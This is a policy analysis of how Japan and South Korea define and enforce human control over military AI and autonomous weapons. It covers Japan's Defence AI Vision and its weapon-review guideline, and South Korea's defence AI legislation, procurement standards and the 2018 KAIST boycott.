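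"Involvement" is no easier to define. Japan uses the word for both the sailor who approves every shot and the engineer who tested the software, so it can describe much closer or much looser control than ultimate command does. The minimum control it requires is lower, because an engineer can be involved without having any authority over an attack, while a commander has that authority and must answer for how others use it. The ministry has raised the minimum a little by requiring a commander.

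An officer guarding a strait with ten armed uncrewed boats might approve each engagement. Alternatively, the officer might assign the boats a stretch of water and a class of enemy vessel, then watch them attack, with the ability to call them off. Or the boats might have those same orders, but the enemy has jammed their radio links. All three arrangements could meet the Basic Policy's demand for involvement, since the officer chose the area and gave the order. They could also be consistent with ultimate command, because the boats are carrying out the officer's orders and the officer answers for them.

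The third arrangement is hard to reconcile with the rest of principle 1, because an officer whose links are down cannot follow what the boats are doing or intervene. If the ministry applies those two requirements strictly, it has gone beyond the Basic Policy and ruled out some engagements that the older wording would have allowed. These requirements, rather than the word "ultimate", are the best evidence for Kyodo's reading.

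But the ministry has kept some discretion. Supervision varies with use and risk, and the means of intervening are required only where necessary. A planner could argue that boats attacking warships in an empty strait need less supervision because they pose little risk to civilians. The ministry also says, in the Vision's parts on uncrewed systems and logistics, that it will consider alternative means of continuing a mission when communications fail or the AI is unavailable. It has not specified what those means would be. A second radio link or a crewed ship would keep the officer in charge, but if software on the boat took over the officer's decisions, nobody could intervene when intervention may matter most.

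A stricter reading would rest on the principle's title, which is about judgement, and on the sentence that people take decisions themselves. If AI may only support those decisions, a boat that selects its own target seems to break the rule. The ministry can answer that the officer took the decision by sending the boat with a defined purpose and authority. That answer is reasonable, but in giving it the ministry would accept that the principle lets a person decide about a class of targets without deciding about any particular one.

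The ministry is more definite about headquarters, where it says it is not aiming for command and control in which AI makes the judgments. AI is to organise information and narrow down options so that commanders can decide faster, and users should be able to see, as far as possible, a proposal's assumptions, sources, confidence and limits. In intelligence work, people make the final assessment of an opponent's intentions. This guidance is more useful to a staff officer than a general reminder about human involvement, because it identifies what to check before accepting a recommendation.

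Training against automation bias does not deal with what the software leaves out. It teaches people to doubt what is on the screen, but is less likely to make them ask what is missing. A commander who receives three options may examine each one carefully and never learn that the system discarded a fourth that was less dangerous to civilians. The commander still decides, but the software has strongly influenced which options are considered.

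The Vision is therefore stricter than the Basic Policy about supervision, intervention and who must answer for the result, but not clearly stricter about approval. If people no longer check each output, the ministry may even end up with fewer approvals than the 2024 footnote implied. This would not necessarily weaken human control, since a good supervisor with time to think can do more than someone who confirms every output, but it depends on how many machines the supervisor has to watch.

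### What the ministry has not fixed

The ministry does not specify in either document who approves an attack, at what step, or with how much time. The approver might be a junior officer at a console or a commander at a distant headquarters. Approval might come when staff draw up a target list, when a weapon launches or when it selects a target. The officer with ten boats might have a minute to consider each engagement, or several boats might find targets within the same five seconds.

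One could defend the silence, since no general policy can set the same interval for stopping an incoming missile and for striking a warehouse, and the ministry's document also covers office software. Detailed orders for particular weapons are a better place for such limits, and armed forces have good reasons to keep those orders secret. But if those orders are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a unit has complied with the published rule, because almost any arrangement with a commander at the top fits its wording.

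Responsibility has a similar weakness. If the boats attack a fishing vessel, we know to question the responsible officer, but that officer may have lacked enough information or a realistic chance to stop the attack. In that case, the rule could simply put the blame on the nearest person.

The ministry wants to judge AI projects by their effect on missions rather than by how many systems it has installed. Possible indicators include the quality and speed of judgement. Quality is harder to measure than speed, particularly when an officer correctly refuses a recommendation and nothing happens. A project team under pressure could report faster decisions as progress even if people had stopped examining the proposals. However, the ministry tells buyers to include human checking and correction in a system's total cost, which suggests that it expects people to do real work and is prepared to pay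 for it.

### From the Vision to the units

*Nhật Bản công bố "Tầm nhìn AI Quốc phòng"*, a report by the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV, quotes Koizumi as saying at his press conference on 27 November that he aimed to ensure that people command and take responsibility. He said that, as the next step, the ministry would quickly draw up an implementation plan based on the three national security documents, turn it into projects and start immediately on whatever it could.

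Those documents are the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government began revising them after she took office and was still doing so in mid-November 2026, when Report's *Japan to unveil new AI defense strategy* (2026) gave the end of the year as the expected date. Koizumi therefore published the principles before the government had announced the strategy on which their implementation plan will be based.

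Officials' disclosures about the revision mostly concern using more AI. In its budget request of August 2026, Japan's Ministry of Defense said that conditions had changed faster and in more complex ways than expected in the 2022 documents, and that it planned to transform the defence force within five years. AI and uncrewed assets are the first two of its nine priorities. Koizumi had already promised in May that the documents would explicitly include the use of AI by the Self-Defense Forces, according to United Daily News' *日本政府擬明文記載 在自衛隊推動善用AI* (2026), which relays his interview with Nikkei. He argued that even the latest equipment is of limited use to a force that cannot judge quickly and accurately. Jiji Press reported that the ministry's study of the Iran war will also inform the revision.

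It matters whether the documents also include the rule on command, because they rank above the Vision. If the government writes the expansion of AI into the strategy but leaves the rule on command in the Vision, an official who has to choose between meeting a deadline and giving people a better means of intervention will have a higher-ranking reason to meet the deadline.

The implementation plan could narrow that gap. For each priority project, the ministry intends to name the organisation in charge and the person responsible, and to set a timetable, resources, indicators and review dates. A plan for armed uncrewed boats could use the same format to state who supervises them, how many one person may supervise and what happens when a link fails. The Vision contains no budget or schedule. 日本時事新聞 observes that the plan and its projects will show in which missions, and at which stages, supervision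 and intervention apply.

The ministry's chief digital officer will oversee much of this work, and will also become its chief AI officer and chief data officer. The detailed organisation and powers will follow. In 2024 the head of the bureau that plans the defence build-up held the digital post. Combining the jobs should help when a project needs data from several services. But the official responsible for spreading AI through the forces may also be responsible for noticing when a unit has too few people to supervise it.

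In the Basic Policy of July 2024, the ministry promised a guideline on the research and development of equipment that uses AI. It issued the guideline eleven months later, in June 2025. Soldiers and sailors who operate the equipment need separate rules, but the ministry has not announced a date for issuing them.

In a paper of March 2026, Japan's Ministry of Defense called uncrewed capability an urgent need and planned a layered coastal defence of uncrewed systems during fiscal 2027. The ministry lists attack and targeting among its purposes for developing and buying such systems. Removing people from dangerous places does not conflict with keeping them in command, since an officer can command from far away. But that command then depends on a working communications link, or on limits the officer set before losing it, and the implementation plan has yet to supply those details.

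## How Japan reviews an AI weapon before developing it

Japan's Ministry of Defense has had a procedure for reviewing the design of AI weapons since June 2025, though crews in the Self-Defense Forces still have no rules on supervising such weapons. Under the ministry's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development*, officials first sort each project by what its AI can affect. They then check that the concept is lawful and keeps people involved, and end any project that fails. They examine the technology of the remaining projects as it develops. Designers therefore have to show a panel what "human involvement" means in their particular weapon.

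Gen Nakatani, then defence minister, said the guideline was meant to manage risk across the ministry's research and development and to let companies know what to expect. He thought this predictability would increase the use of AI in equipment (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025). Hinata-Yamaguchi adds that the ministry wanted to reassure universities, which have long hesitated to work with the military, and allies who doubt Japan's information security.

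The ministry's combat-support vessel is a useful example for following the procedure. In an August 2023 project evaluation, Japan's Ministry of Defense described it as a stealthy uncrewed boat that supports crewed warships, carries equipment for tasks such as surveillance or launching anti-ship missiles, and dives to evade threats. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries is responsible for designing and building the vessel, which is about 40 metres long and weighs about 300 tonnes, according to Shephard Media's *Japanese navy bets on autonomous technology for the future* (2025).

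Suppose engineers propose a similar boat with a classifier, software that has learned from images and radar tracks to label ships as warships, merchant vessels or fishing boats. (This example and its figures are invented.) In their first design, a commander sends the boat to patrol a busy sea for three weeks and sink enemy warships. The boat fires whenever the classifier's confidence is high enough, and reports afterwards.

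### Sorting projects by what the AI affects

Officials first determine whether the AI's output affects a function with destructive capability in the same system. If it does not, the project is low-risk, and the project office assesses its own work against the technical requirements at progress meetings and similar occasions. No panel reviews it. Any other project goes to the legal and policy review, and if it passes, the ministry classes it as high-risk.

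In the first design, the classifier triggers the launch, so the boat clearly needs a review. The boat would probably be low-risk if the machine-learning software only steered it around other ships, and people found targets on ordinary radar and fired the missiles themselves.

A boat is harder to place if its classifier only displays the label "warship" on an officer's screen and the officer decides whether to fire. The ministry chose the word "affect", which is broader than "control", and a label that persuades an officer to fire affects the launcher in any ordinary sense. An engineer who wanted to avoid a panel could still point out that the software does not operate the launcher. Software at a headquarters that recommends targets to many units is more likely to count as low-risk, since the system it belongs to may contain no weapon.

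The ministry does not say who sorts the projects. If the project office does, it also decides whether anyone else examines the project. Low-risk projects skip the ministry's test for weapons that operate without human involvement, although the project office must still do its own check on operator control.

### The legal and policy review

The Internal AI Meeting (部内AI会議) conducts this review before a project starts. *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), a three-page overview from Japan's Ministry of Defense, shows a panel of officials reviewing a project manager who is also an official. The panel makes the ministry's overall decisions about AI equipment, and its reviewers must include legal experts and staff from the offices in charge. No prototype exists yet, so the reviewers judge the planned functions and how they are expected to be used.

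Requirement A-1 is legality, which Japan demands of every weapon, with or without AI. Reviewers ask whether the concept includes measures against superfluous injury and allows for distinction and proportionality. They also ask whether it allows for precaution from the choice of target through the attack, and whether it complies with all other applicable international and domestic law.

The boat's missiles are ordinary, so superfluous injury is unlikely to be a problem. Distinction depends on the classifier, and the engineers could offer test results from similar software. They would struggle more with proportionality and precaution, because the classifier may correctly label a warship while thirty fishing boats shelter beside it, and nobody looks at the scene before the boat fires. The first design ought to fail on this point. The engineers could improve it by keeping the boat out of fishing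 grounds and making it hold fire whenever another vessel is close to the target.

Requirement A-2 is that the project must not be an autonomous lethal weapon that operates completely without human involvement. The ministry took it from Japan's 2024 working paper for the UN and turned it into two questions for reviewers:

- Does the concept allow an appropriate level of human judgement to intervene, and does it ensure operation within a responsible chain of human command and control?
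- Is the project developing an autonomous weapon with lethal force that operates completely without human involvement?

To pass the review, a project's designers must be able to tell the panel that the weapon meets the requirements on human judgement and command and is not completely autonomous. This is stricter than the working paper, because a weapon can have some human involvement and still lack an appropriate level of human judgement. Japan's diplomats did not clearly propose to forbid such a weapon, but its designers could not honestly tell the panel that it meets the judgement requirement.

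The English working paper left unclear whether missing judgement and a missing chain of command are extra conditions for a ban. The Japanese text of the Ministry of Defense's guideline also helps to settle this. It attaches both phrases to the forbidden weapon with ような, roughly "of the kind that", so they read more naturally as describing a weapon without human involvement than as adding conditions.

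On a fair reading, the three-week patrol fails A-2, because no person exercises judgement about any attack, or even about conditions in the area, for weeks at a time. A lenient panel could still pass it, because A-2's heading excludes only weapons that operate completely without human involvement, and a commander did send the boat to sea. But the ministry lists both questions as criteria, so a panel that relied on the heading alone would ignore half of its instructions.

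The ministry then cancels the research and development because the weapon may cause unacceptable consequences. Presumably the engineers can propose a different concept. They might require an officer on a crewed ship to approve each launch after seeing the target, which should satisfy both A-2 questions. Or they might let the boat fire by itself, but only for six hours, in an area 20 kilometres across, at one class of warship. That would probably pass too, since Japan's diplomats recommend such limits.

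The answer changes somewhere between six hours and three weeks, and the ministry gives no number for "appropriate" here either. It could still publish the limits a panel accepted for one type of boat, or at least record them so that the next panel has a basis for comparison.

### The technical review

The Internal Expert Meeting (部内有識者会議), a panel of ministry staff with specialist knowledge of AI, reviews the technology and consults outside experts when it needs them. It checks whether the prototype has the functions it would need to keep meeting the legal and policy requirements in service. It does this before the project starts, before design approval, before testing and before operations begin.

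The ministry lists seven technical requirements, B-1 to B-7. The first two concern the people who will operate the weapon. On B-1, human responsibility, reviewers ask:

- Does the design allow operators to be involved and exercise control at an appropriate time and to an appropriate degree?
- Does the project clearly define the roles of the AI and the operator?
- Does it clearly define the responsibility that the operator bears?

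On B-2, the operator's understanding, they ask:

- Can operators become familiar enough with the system's behaviour, performance range and operation to use it properly?
- Does the design include measures against excessive reliance on the AI?
- Does it give operators a way to improve the system when they notice a malfunction while monitoring it?

The question about timing could do the most to prevent token approval. The redesigned boat, for example, cannot fire until an officer agrees. But an officer who sees only the word "warship" and has eight seconds to respond can judge almost nothing, even though a person is involved in every launch. The engineers could make approval more meaningful by alerting the officer earlier, showing the camera picture and the position of nearby vessels, and treating silence as a refusal.

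Without defined roles, the officer may assume that the software checks for fishing boats near the target, while the programmers assume that the officer does. A written division of work would expose the misunderstanding before anyone builds the console. Defining responsibility is easier but less useful by itself, because a project can name a responsible officer without giving that officer time to act.

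For each milestone, the table lists evidence that might persuade the panel, evidence that should worry it, and a change that could keep the project from being rejected. The ministry sets no such thresholds.

| Milestone | Evidence for the boat | Evidence against it | Possible redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project starts | A list of every decision the officer takes | A statement that an operator "supervises", with no tasks or times | Assign each check to the officer or the software |
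| Before design approval | A console with a picture, a map and two minutes to decide | A label, a button and eight seconds | Alert the officer sooner and block any launch without an answer |
| Before testing | A test plan with civilian traffic, fog and jamming | A plan for clear-weather runs against empty barges | Add realistic traffic and a separate lock on the launcher |
| Before operations | Crews reject most false identifications that trainers insert | Crews accept nearly all of them | Retrain crews, or hide the label until the officer has examined the picture |

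In an appendix, the ministry gives examples of optional tools for these checks, mostly from a US Department of Defense toolkit. One is a nine-question survey of how much people trust a system. Sailors who score highly might be trusting a bad classifier, so the classifier itself would also need testing. Another tool attaches a confidence score and an outlier score to each prediction. A high outlier score could indicate to the officer that the boat has met a ship unlike any in its training data, in which case a high confidence score is least reliable.

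The other requirements are fairness, verifiability and transparency, reliability and validity, safety, and legal compliance (B-3 to B-7). The tools suggested for fairness are mostly for detecting discrimination by attributes such as race or gender, but biased data is also a problem for a missile boat. If its classifier learned from many steel trawlers and few small wooden boats, its mistakes may mainly affect the crews of wooden boats. For reliability, the panel asks about several measures of performance and about data that simulate operating conditions throughout development. For safety, it looks for a mechanism that reduces the risk of malfunction or serious accident, such as the lock on the launcher.

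The ministry does not say what happens to a project that fails the technical review. Presumably a panel can hold it at the milestone until the engineers fix the fault. The ministry also wants the legal and policy requirements confirmed again as work proceeds. This could matter if sea trials show that the boat's radio link often fails, because the engineers would be tempted to let the boat fire without approval. That would be a new concept, which should go back to the Internal AI Meeting.

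### Weapons that may escape the review

The ministry defines AI in the guideline as software that uses machine learning, following the Basic Policy of 2024. Suppose the engineers replaced the classifier with a handwritten rule to fire at any vessel that is longer than 100 metres, moves faster than 20 knots and does not broadcast its identity. If nothing else aboard used machine learning, the boat would contain no AI under this definition. The guideline would not require a panel to ask about human judgement, although the boat would be just as autonomous as before and probably worse at recognising ships. The law and Japan's declared intention on such weapons would still apply, but the ministry would need another occasion to check compliance. It could close this gap by applying A-2 to any weapon that selects its own targets, whatever software it uses.

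The procedure also does not cover weapons that Japan buys finished, such as a boat ordered from abroad, because the guideline applies to research and development from the concept stage, mainly prototype projects. The ministry's promise on unlawful equipment and the treaty duty to review new weapons still apply to purchases, but neither includes the guideline's questions about timing, over-reliance and operator control.

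There is little public evidence of how the ministry checks purchases. According to drone.jp, the ministry chose the V-BAT, an American-made surveillance drone, after assessing communications and sensor performance, alternatives and project management. This case does not show how officials would treat an armed AI system, because the ministry chose the drone before it issued the guideline, and an unarmed surveillance drone would be low-risk anyway.

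A later change of use could also escape review. The ministry's own vessel, for example, is meant to carry different mission equipment at different times. Engineers could develop it with only surveillance equipment, assess it themselves as low-risk and deliver it to the fleet. If the fleet later added a missile launcher and connected it to the same classifier, the AI would affect a destructive function. Officials ought to reassess the boat's risk at that point, but the guideline does not require them to if research and development has ended.

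Japan's Ministry of Defense recommends that units test prototypes and take over risk management once checks have reduced the risk to a level they can manage. It does not say what units must do after that, for instance when they retrain the classifier on new images. In the Japanese appendix, the ministry quotes a B-5 question on whether the project has considered the effects of retraining in service, but the question is missing from the list that reviewers use and from the English translation of the appendix. It may be left over from an earlier draft. The Defence AI Vision calls for monitoring and periodic re-evaluation in service, so the ministry may yet restore the question in a rule for units.

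Projects that had already begun when the guideline appeared are handled case by case, depending on how far they have progressed. They include the vessel on which the example is based, for which Japan's Ministry of Defense requested about ¥24.8 billion in the fiscal 2024 budget, more than a year before the guideline existed. Of the four example AI projects in the ministry's overview, only the one on uncrewed ground vehicles, due to start in fiscal 2025, might not have begun by the time the guideline appeared.

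Treating the vessel individually need not exempt it from review. The ministry scheduled its tests for fiscal 2026 to 2030, so officials could still apply the technical questions before testing and before operations. But once a shipyard has built the vessel, it is more awkward to ask whether the concept should exist, because cancelling it would write off most of a prototype budget of about ¥24.5 billion.

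The ministry can also change A-2 itself. It says the requirement reflects current policy, and it will consider revising it if Japan comes to support new ideas in international talks. The test could become tougher if countries agree in Geneva on stricter human control, or weaker if the international consensus loosens. The ministry has less room to change A-1, which is based on international law that a ministry guideline cannot revise.

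### The ministry as its own judge

When Japan's Ministry of Defense released the guideline, Jiji Press questioned whether a check by insiders could be objective. The Internal AI Meeting centres on the Acquisition, Technology & Logistics Agency, the part of the ministry that develops and buys equipment. The same agency evaluated and proposed the combat-support vessel. The Foreign Ministry, which negotiates on autonomous weapons, takes no part in the reviews. The defence ministry answered that it regularly shares its views on such weapons with the Foreign Ministry. Outside experts may comment on technical risks, but the defence ministry decides whether a project is appropriate.

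Shared views are a weak substitute for a seat on the panel. A diplomat who knows the ministry's general position may still never see the concept for a particular boat, which determines what "appropriate" means for that boat. There is a good reason to keep reviews inside the ministry, since details of a weapon's sensors would help an enemy defeat it. But secrecy does not require the agency that develops a weapon to also lead the panel that may cancel it.

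According to the agency's 2015 rules on external evaluation, Japan's Ministry of Defense has already set up an organisationally independent committee that hears outside academics on the technical aspects of research projects. The committee exists to improve planning and has no stated role in deciding whether a weapon is lawful or leaves enough to human judgement. Still, because it exists, it is hard to argue that outsiders cannot see such projects at all. Officials could give a few security-cleared lawyers and engineers a permanent place in the AI reviews instead of inviting comments when the panel thinks it needs them.

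Jiji Press reported that reviewers may need a contractor's training data and algorithms, which the contractor may regard as valuable property. The guideline has no legal force, so the ministry might have to write disclosure terms into contracts. A senior official told Jiji that the ministry wanted to work out a balance, including intellectual property protection, through dialogue with the defence industry. The Japan Times also reported that the guideline's effectiveness depends on how much data companies disclose.

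The official described a process but left the minimum undecided. If the boat's supplier refuses to reveal which ships the classifier was trained on, the panel cannot properly judge bias or verify how the supplier built the software. The panel could catch many errors by running its own tests, but testers may not think to include a type of vessel missing from the training data, such as a wooden fishing boat. Nakatani's two purposes conflict here, because a ministry that wants more companies to take part has a reason to ask them for less information. A contract could at least give reviewers confidential access to the data and let the panel stop the project if the company refuses to provide it.

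### Reviews since June 2025

A project on small attack drones is the best candidate for an early review. In an evaluation of August 2025, two months after the guideline, Japan's Ministry of Defense proposed drones that search for, identify and quickly destroy boats and light armoured vehicles around islands. The project concerns "multi-agent technology", in which units that can each make their own decisions coordinate towards a shared goal. The ministry planned to spend about ¥2.5 billion on prototypes from fiscal 2026 to 2028 and to run its own tests in fiscal 2028 and 2029. According to the evaluation summary, it wants several drones to act together because defences against single drones have improved so much.

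If these drones use machine learning to identify targets, both panels should have examined the project before work began, and the first reviews would have taken place between late 2025 and 2026. If programmers wrote all the identification and coordination rules by hand, the project could fall outside the guideline. The ministry does not appear to have announced how it classified the drones, whether a review took place or what the panels decided.

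The same is true of other projects. In 2025 the ministry left the detailed review procedures and the organisation of the panels to separate rules, which it does not seem to have published. No refusal is publicly known. This is equally weak evidence that the panels approve everything and that every project deserved to pass, because a project rejected before it starts may never appear in a budget document. The ministry could show whether the panels approve everything by publishing a yearly count of projects reviewed, sent back and cancelled, which would not reveal any weapon's details.

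Version 1 of the guideline still appears to be in force. The ministry calls it a living document, but no second version seems to have followed, and Hinata-Yamaguchi treated the June 2025 text as current in March 2026. Since then the ministry has replaced the Basic Policy, from which the guideline takes its mandate and its definition of AI. The new Defence AI Vision requires operational deployment, as well as research and development, to comply with international humanitarian law and domestic law, according to The Straits Times. The ministry could use Koizumi's promised implementation plan to extend the review to purchases, hand-coded autonomy and changes to weapons already in service, but officials have not announced any such extension.

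## South Korea's rules on human control and the gaps in its law

South Korea has no published counterpart to Japan's review of AI weapons. Its defence ministry also does not appear to have published a directive or ethics code on how much control soldiers must keep over such weapons, though it may have an internal one. The ministry planned a comprehensive defence AI policy for early 2026, but this does not seem to have appeared. The closest South Korea has to a binding rule is a bill that members of the National Assembly introduced in January 2026, which apparently had not become law by November. Until it passes, the government's most detailed public statement on the role of people in military AI is in a paper for the United Nations.

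### What the government has promised

In 2025 South Korea sent the UN its views on military AI, excluding lethal autonomous weapons. It promised that people would remain responsible for the use and effects of AI and would never transfer that responsibility to machines. It also said personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what a system produces. It wrote that "appropriate human involvement needs to be maintained", including "appropriate measures that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force". This wording is close to that of the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit on military AI, which South Korea hosted.

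These phrases do not commit the government to much. The government does not explain how to judge what is appropriate, and a training course could count as a measure that "relates to" control. The phrases also do not match its 2024 position that the law of armed conflict does not always require human involvement in an autonomous weapon. South Korea has therefore promised human involvement for software that sorts intelligence or advises a commander, but not for a weapon that picks its own targets.

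The two positions do not contradict each other, because a government may choose to do more than the law requires. But the 2025 promise does not cover the weapons for which it would matter most. It is also a promise to other governments, so a soldier who ignored it would not be disobeying an order.

The ministry has bodies that could turn the promise into an order. In 2024 it set up a Defense Data and AI Committee, its highest decision-making body on the subject, and in 2025 an AI policy team. In January 2026 it added a deputy minister whose responsibilities include combat power, logistics and information systems. Choi describes the post as a control tower for spreading AI through the forces, so the deputy minister has a reason to want projects to move quickly.

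Two civilian documents from 2026 also touch on the subject. The government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), lists an "AI-based defence power" among its twelve fields, but as a goal rather than a rule. In August, several ministries jointly issued national AI ethics principles, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), which warn of excessive dependence on AI and weakened human autonomy. These concerns also apply to officers who use AI for targeting, but the ministries wrote the principles as common values for everyone who develops or uses AI, not as military orders.

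### The defence exclusion in the AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed a general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*. The Act supports the AI industry and addresses the risks of AI, but it leaves out most of what concerns the armed forces. It does not apply to AI "developed and used only for national defence or national security purposes" (in translation) that a presidential decree specifies (ZDNet Korea, *유용원·부승찬 의원 '국방인공지능법' 대표발의*, 2026).

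The exclusion applies only to AI that is solely for defence and that the decree covers, though people often shorten this to "defence is exempt". Suppose a company sells the same image-recognition software to shopping centres and to the army for its border cameras. The Act could still apply, because the company did not develop the software only for defence. A version retrained on pictures of tanks and used only by the army would fall outside the Act if the decree covers it. Even where the Act applies, it would not settle when a soldier may let a machine fire.

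Military AI is still subject to international humanitarian law, the duty to review new weapons, acquisition law and the ministry's directives. Officers also remain responsible for their orders. A commander who sends a drone to attack a market breaks the law whatever software the drone runs. But South Korea has no public rule on how much a commander must know before relying on the software, or on when somebody must be able to stop it.

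The government agrees there is a gap. On 6 November 2026 its National AI Strategy Committee approved a framework for AI legislation, as OhmyNews (2026) reported in *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*. Legislators had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI since the current Assembly opened. The committee wants ministries to amend existing laws before they write new ones, except in defence and national security, where it gives priority to separate legislation.

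### The defence AI bill

The bill that could fill the gap has support from both main parties. Yoo Yong-weon of the conservative People Power Party and Boo Seung-chan of the governing Democratic Party drafted it, and 33 legislators signed it. They submitted it on 27 January 2026, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026), or on 28 January, according to ZDNet Korea.

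According to ZDNet Korea's paraphrase, the law's clause on human control would guarantee human intervention (인적 개입) where an automated decision risks serious harm to a person's life or body. This would be a real change because it would make human intervention a statutory requirement, which Japan has not done. The extent of the change would depend on the clause's wording.

"Intervention" could mean approving an attack, stopping one, or setting limits before launch. If somebody must be able to intervene during the flight, the loitering munition in the earlier example, which has lost its radio link, would break the rule, and South Korea's domestic standard would be stricter than the one it defends at the UN. If the launch order counts as intervention, almost any weapon would comply.

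The word "decision" may mean that the clause never applies to software that only recommends, because an officer who accepts its proposal, however hastily, has formally made the decision. Read literally, "person" includes enemy soldiers, so the clause would cover nearly every lethal engagement that a machine decides. If the ministry read it as protecting only civilians and South Korean troops, the clause might not cover an autonomous weapon used where neither was present. Under either reading, it might not cover a system that shoots down unmanned missiles. That exclusion is probably sensible, because nobody has time to approve each shot.

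The bill is mostly about building up military AI. The defence minister would write a basic plan every three years, a new committee would decide on policy, and the state would set up a policy centre and a safety institute. The bill also covers training data, standards and specialist staff. In Yang's *유용원·부승찬 의원, ‘국방인공지능법’ 제정안 공동대표발의*, the sponsors stress that they want to keep regulation to a minimum and set only basic principles and management standards, and Boo says that the bill is not regulation.

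The bill would make the safety institute responsible for the safety and reliability of military AI, and it also provides for risk management of systems that could seriously affect safety in operation. With access to prototypes, the institute could do much of what Japan's expert panel does. However, ZDNet Korea mentions no power to stop a project, and without one, a weapon could enter service even if the institute found a fault in it.

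The sponsors would also allow a separate acquisition procedure for weapons that the forces need quickly or that are technically innovative. AI weapons will often be both. A shorter procedure could still test them well, since frequent small tests suit software that changes every month better than a single large test at the end. But it would be easy to save time by dropping the tests with human operators, which are slow to arrange.

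The defence AI bill has moved more slowly than planned. According to Choi, the Assembly meant to enact it by the second quarter of 2026. In April the Assembly's defence committee passed 19 other bills, including one to support defence semiconductors (Ministry of National Defense, *Will Spare No Effort to Ensure Smooth Implementation of Legislation*, 2026). The AI bill was still before the committee in September, and a commander's final control was one of the open issues (Oh, *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*, 2026). In October the ministry was aiming for enactment by the end of the year (Financial News, *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화*, 2026). It is somewhat encouraging that legislators are arguing about command at all, since they could have passed a bill on data centres and left the question for later.

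### Writing control into procurement

The defence ministry and the procurement agency, DAPA, could require human control as a condition for accepting a weapon without waiting for the National Assembly to act. In an opinion article, *국방부, 피지컬 AI 시대 진입* (2026), law professor Park Jeong-in lists the texts that govern acceptance: the Defense Acquisition Program Act, the law on defence information systems, two ministry directives (one on force development and one on information systems), and the standards for testing weapons. Park's main concern is that drones from different makers cannot communicate with each other. Park proposes making interoperability a mandatory performance requirement and having companies prove it in trials.

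The same method would work for human control. In Park's example, an unidentified boat approaches the coast at night, and a group of drones, uncrewed boats and ground vehicles divide the work of investigating it. The commander gives the group a goal and some prohibitions, such as not approaching civilian vessels, but does not steer any of the machines. If one machine fails, another takes over its task.

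Human control could fail if a drone took over another's task without the prohibitions attached to it. DAPA could require that every prohibition passes to the replacement, that an order to stop reaches the whole group within a set time, and that armed machines hold fire if they lose contact. Engineers could test each of these hypothetical requirements by jamming the radios or switching off a drone and observing how the others respond. Such tests could show that a contractor had failed to comply, which would be hard to show under a requirement for "appropriate human involvement".

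DAPA's working group on standards for AI weapons would be well suited to drafting requirements of this kind. A standard would bind a contractor only once officials wrote it into a project's requirements or contract. Park complains of a similar weakness in South Korea's open-architecture rules for uncrewed systems, which are only recommendations unless they are included in tender documents, contracts and tests.

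Japan's officials review whether a weapon's concept leaves enough to human judgement, and they can cancel the project before anyone builds the weapon. Under procurement standards, a South Korean test officer would check whether the finished weapon meets its specification. If the specification allowed an armed boat to hunt by itself for three weeks, a boat that did so reliably would pass. But procurement standards would be enforceable through contracts, unlike Japan's guideline, and DAPA could apply them to weapons bought abroad, which the guideline doesn't cover. South Korea could adopt both, but if it had to start with one, the power to cancel seems more valuable, because testing can't correct a flawed specification.

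In a second article, *AI 시대, 국방부가 전투기보다 먼저 바꿔야 할 것* (2026), Park argues that South Korea has still not properly settled who is responsible when military AI makes a mistake or an enemy tampers with its data. Park wants the forces to record what information the AI received, why it reached its judgement and who approved the result. Park also wants them to test systems with broken sensors, lost communications and deliberate deception, since average accuracy in peacetime is a poor guide to performance in war. Officials could write most of these requirements into contracts now. The exception is recording why the AI reached its judgement, because engineers often cannot explain a neural network's output in terms useful to an investigator.

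### The KAIST boycott

The best-known South Korean pledge on meaningful human control came from KAIST, the country's leading science and technology university. In February 2018 KAIST opened a research centre on defence and AI with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries signed an open letter organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. They said they would boycott all collaboration with KAIST until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

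KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, replied that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. He also promised that it would do no research against human dignity, including on "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The researchers called off the boycott within days.

The boycott led a South Korean institution to publicly accept a standard that its government still had not adopted six years later. The institution was unusually easy to pressure because universities, unlike defence ministries, need foreign co-authors and visitors. The researchers obtained a promise but no inspection, and Shin denied ever having planned such weapons, so it is hard to say whether anyone at the centre changed what they were doing.

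The pledge also did not bind Hanwha. Choi lists a loitering weapon that Hanwha's defence companies aim to finish by 2029, which would use AI to detect targets in flight and launch attack drones at them. The weapon might or might not require a person to approve each strike. For a company, that depends on what the customer orders, which is another reason to put the requirement in the contract.

### Fewer soldiers, more missiles and less time

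Yoo, the bill's co-sponsor, expects South Korea's shortage of conscripts to worsen and says the country will struggle to maintain even 300,000 troops by 2040. The AI already used to monitor parts of the border need not weaken human control, and may improve it if a camera alert wakes a sleeping sentry. But human control becomes difficult when there are too few people to examine the machines' reports.

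North Korea's missiles create a different pressure. South Korea's response has three parts: the Kill Chain, to find and strike missiles before launch; air and missile defence, to intercept those that get through; and a plan for massive retaliation. Choi describes how AI is meant to support all three. In the Kill Chain, it would identify and track targets and shorten the time to a strike decision. In missile defence, it would predict trajectories and allocate interceptors. In retaliation, it would manage target lists and assess damage.

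These tasks call for very different amounts of human judgement. An interceptor that destroys an incoming missile over the sea is unlikely to kill anyone, and people may die if it has to wait for approval. A Kill Chain strike could start a war. If software misclassifies a missile crew's exercise as preparation for a launch, South Korea might attack a nuclear-armed country by mistake.

Choi, a research fellow at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, says AI could make a crisis worse in several ways. Imperfect predictions add uncertainty and may cause unintended escalation. Faster decisions leave less time to talk to the other side. Networked forces depend on a few hubs, so Seoul or Washington could mistake a limited electronic attack on one hub for an attempt to paralyse the whole command system. And if North Korea's leaders believed that AI could find and destroy their arsenal, they might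 use their weapons early.

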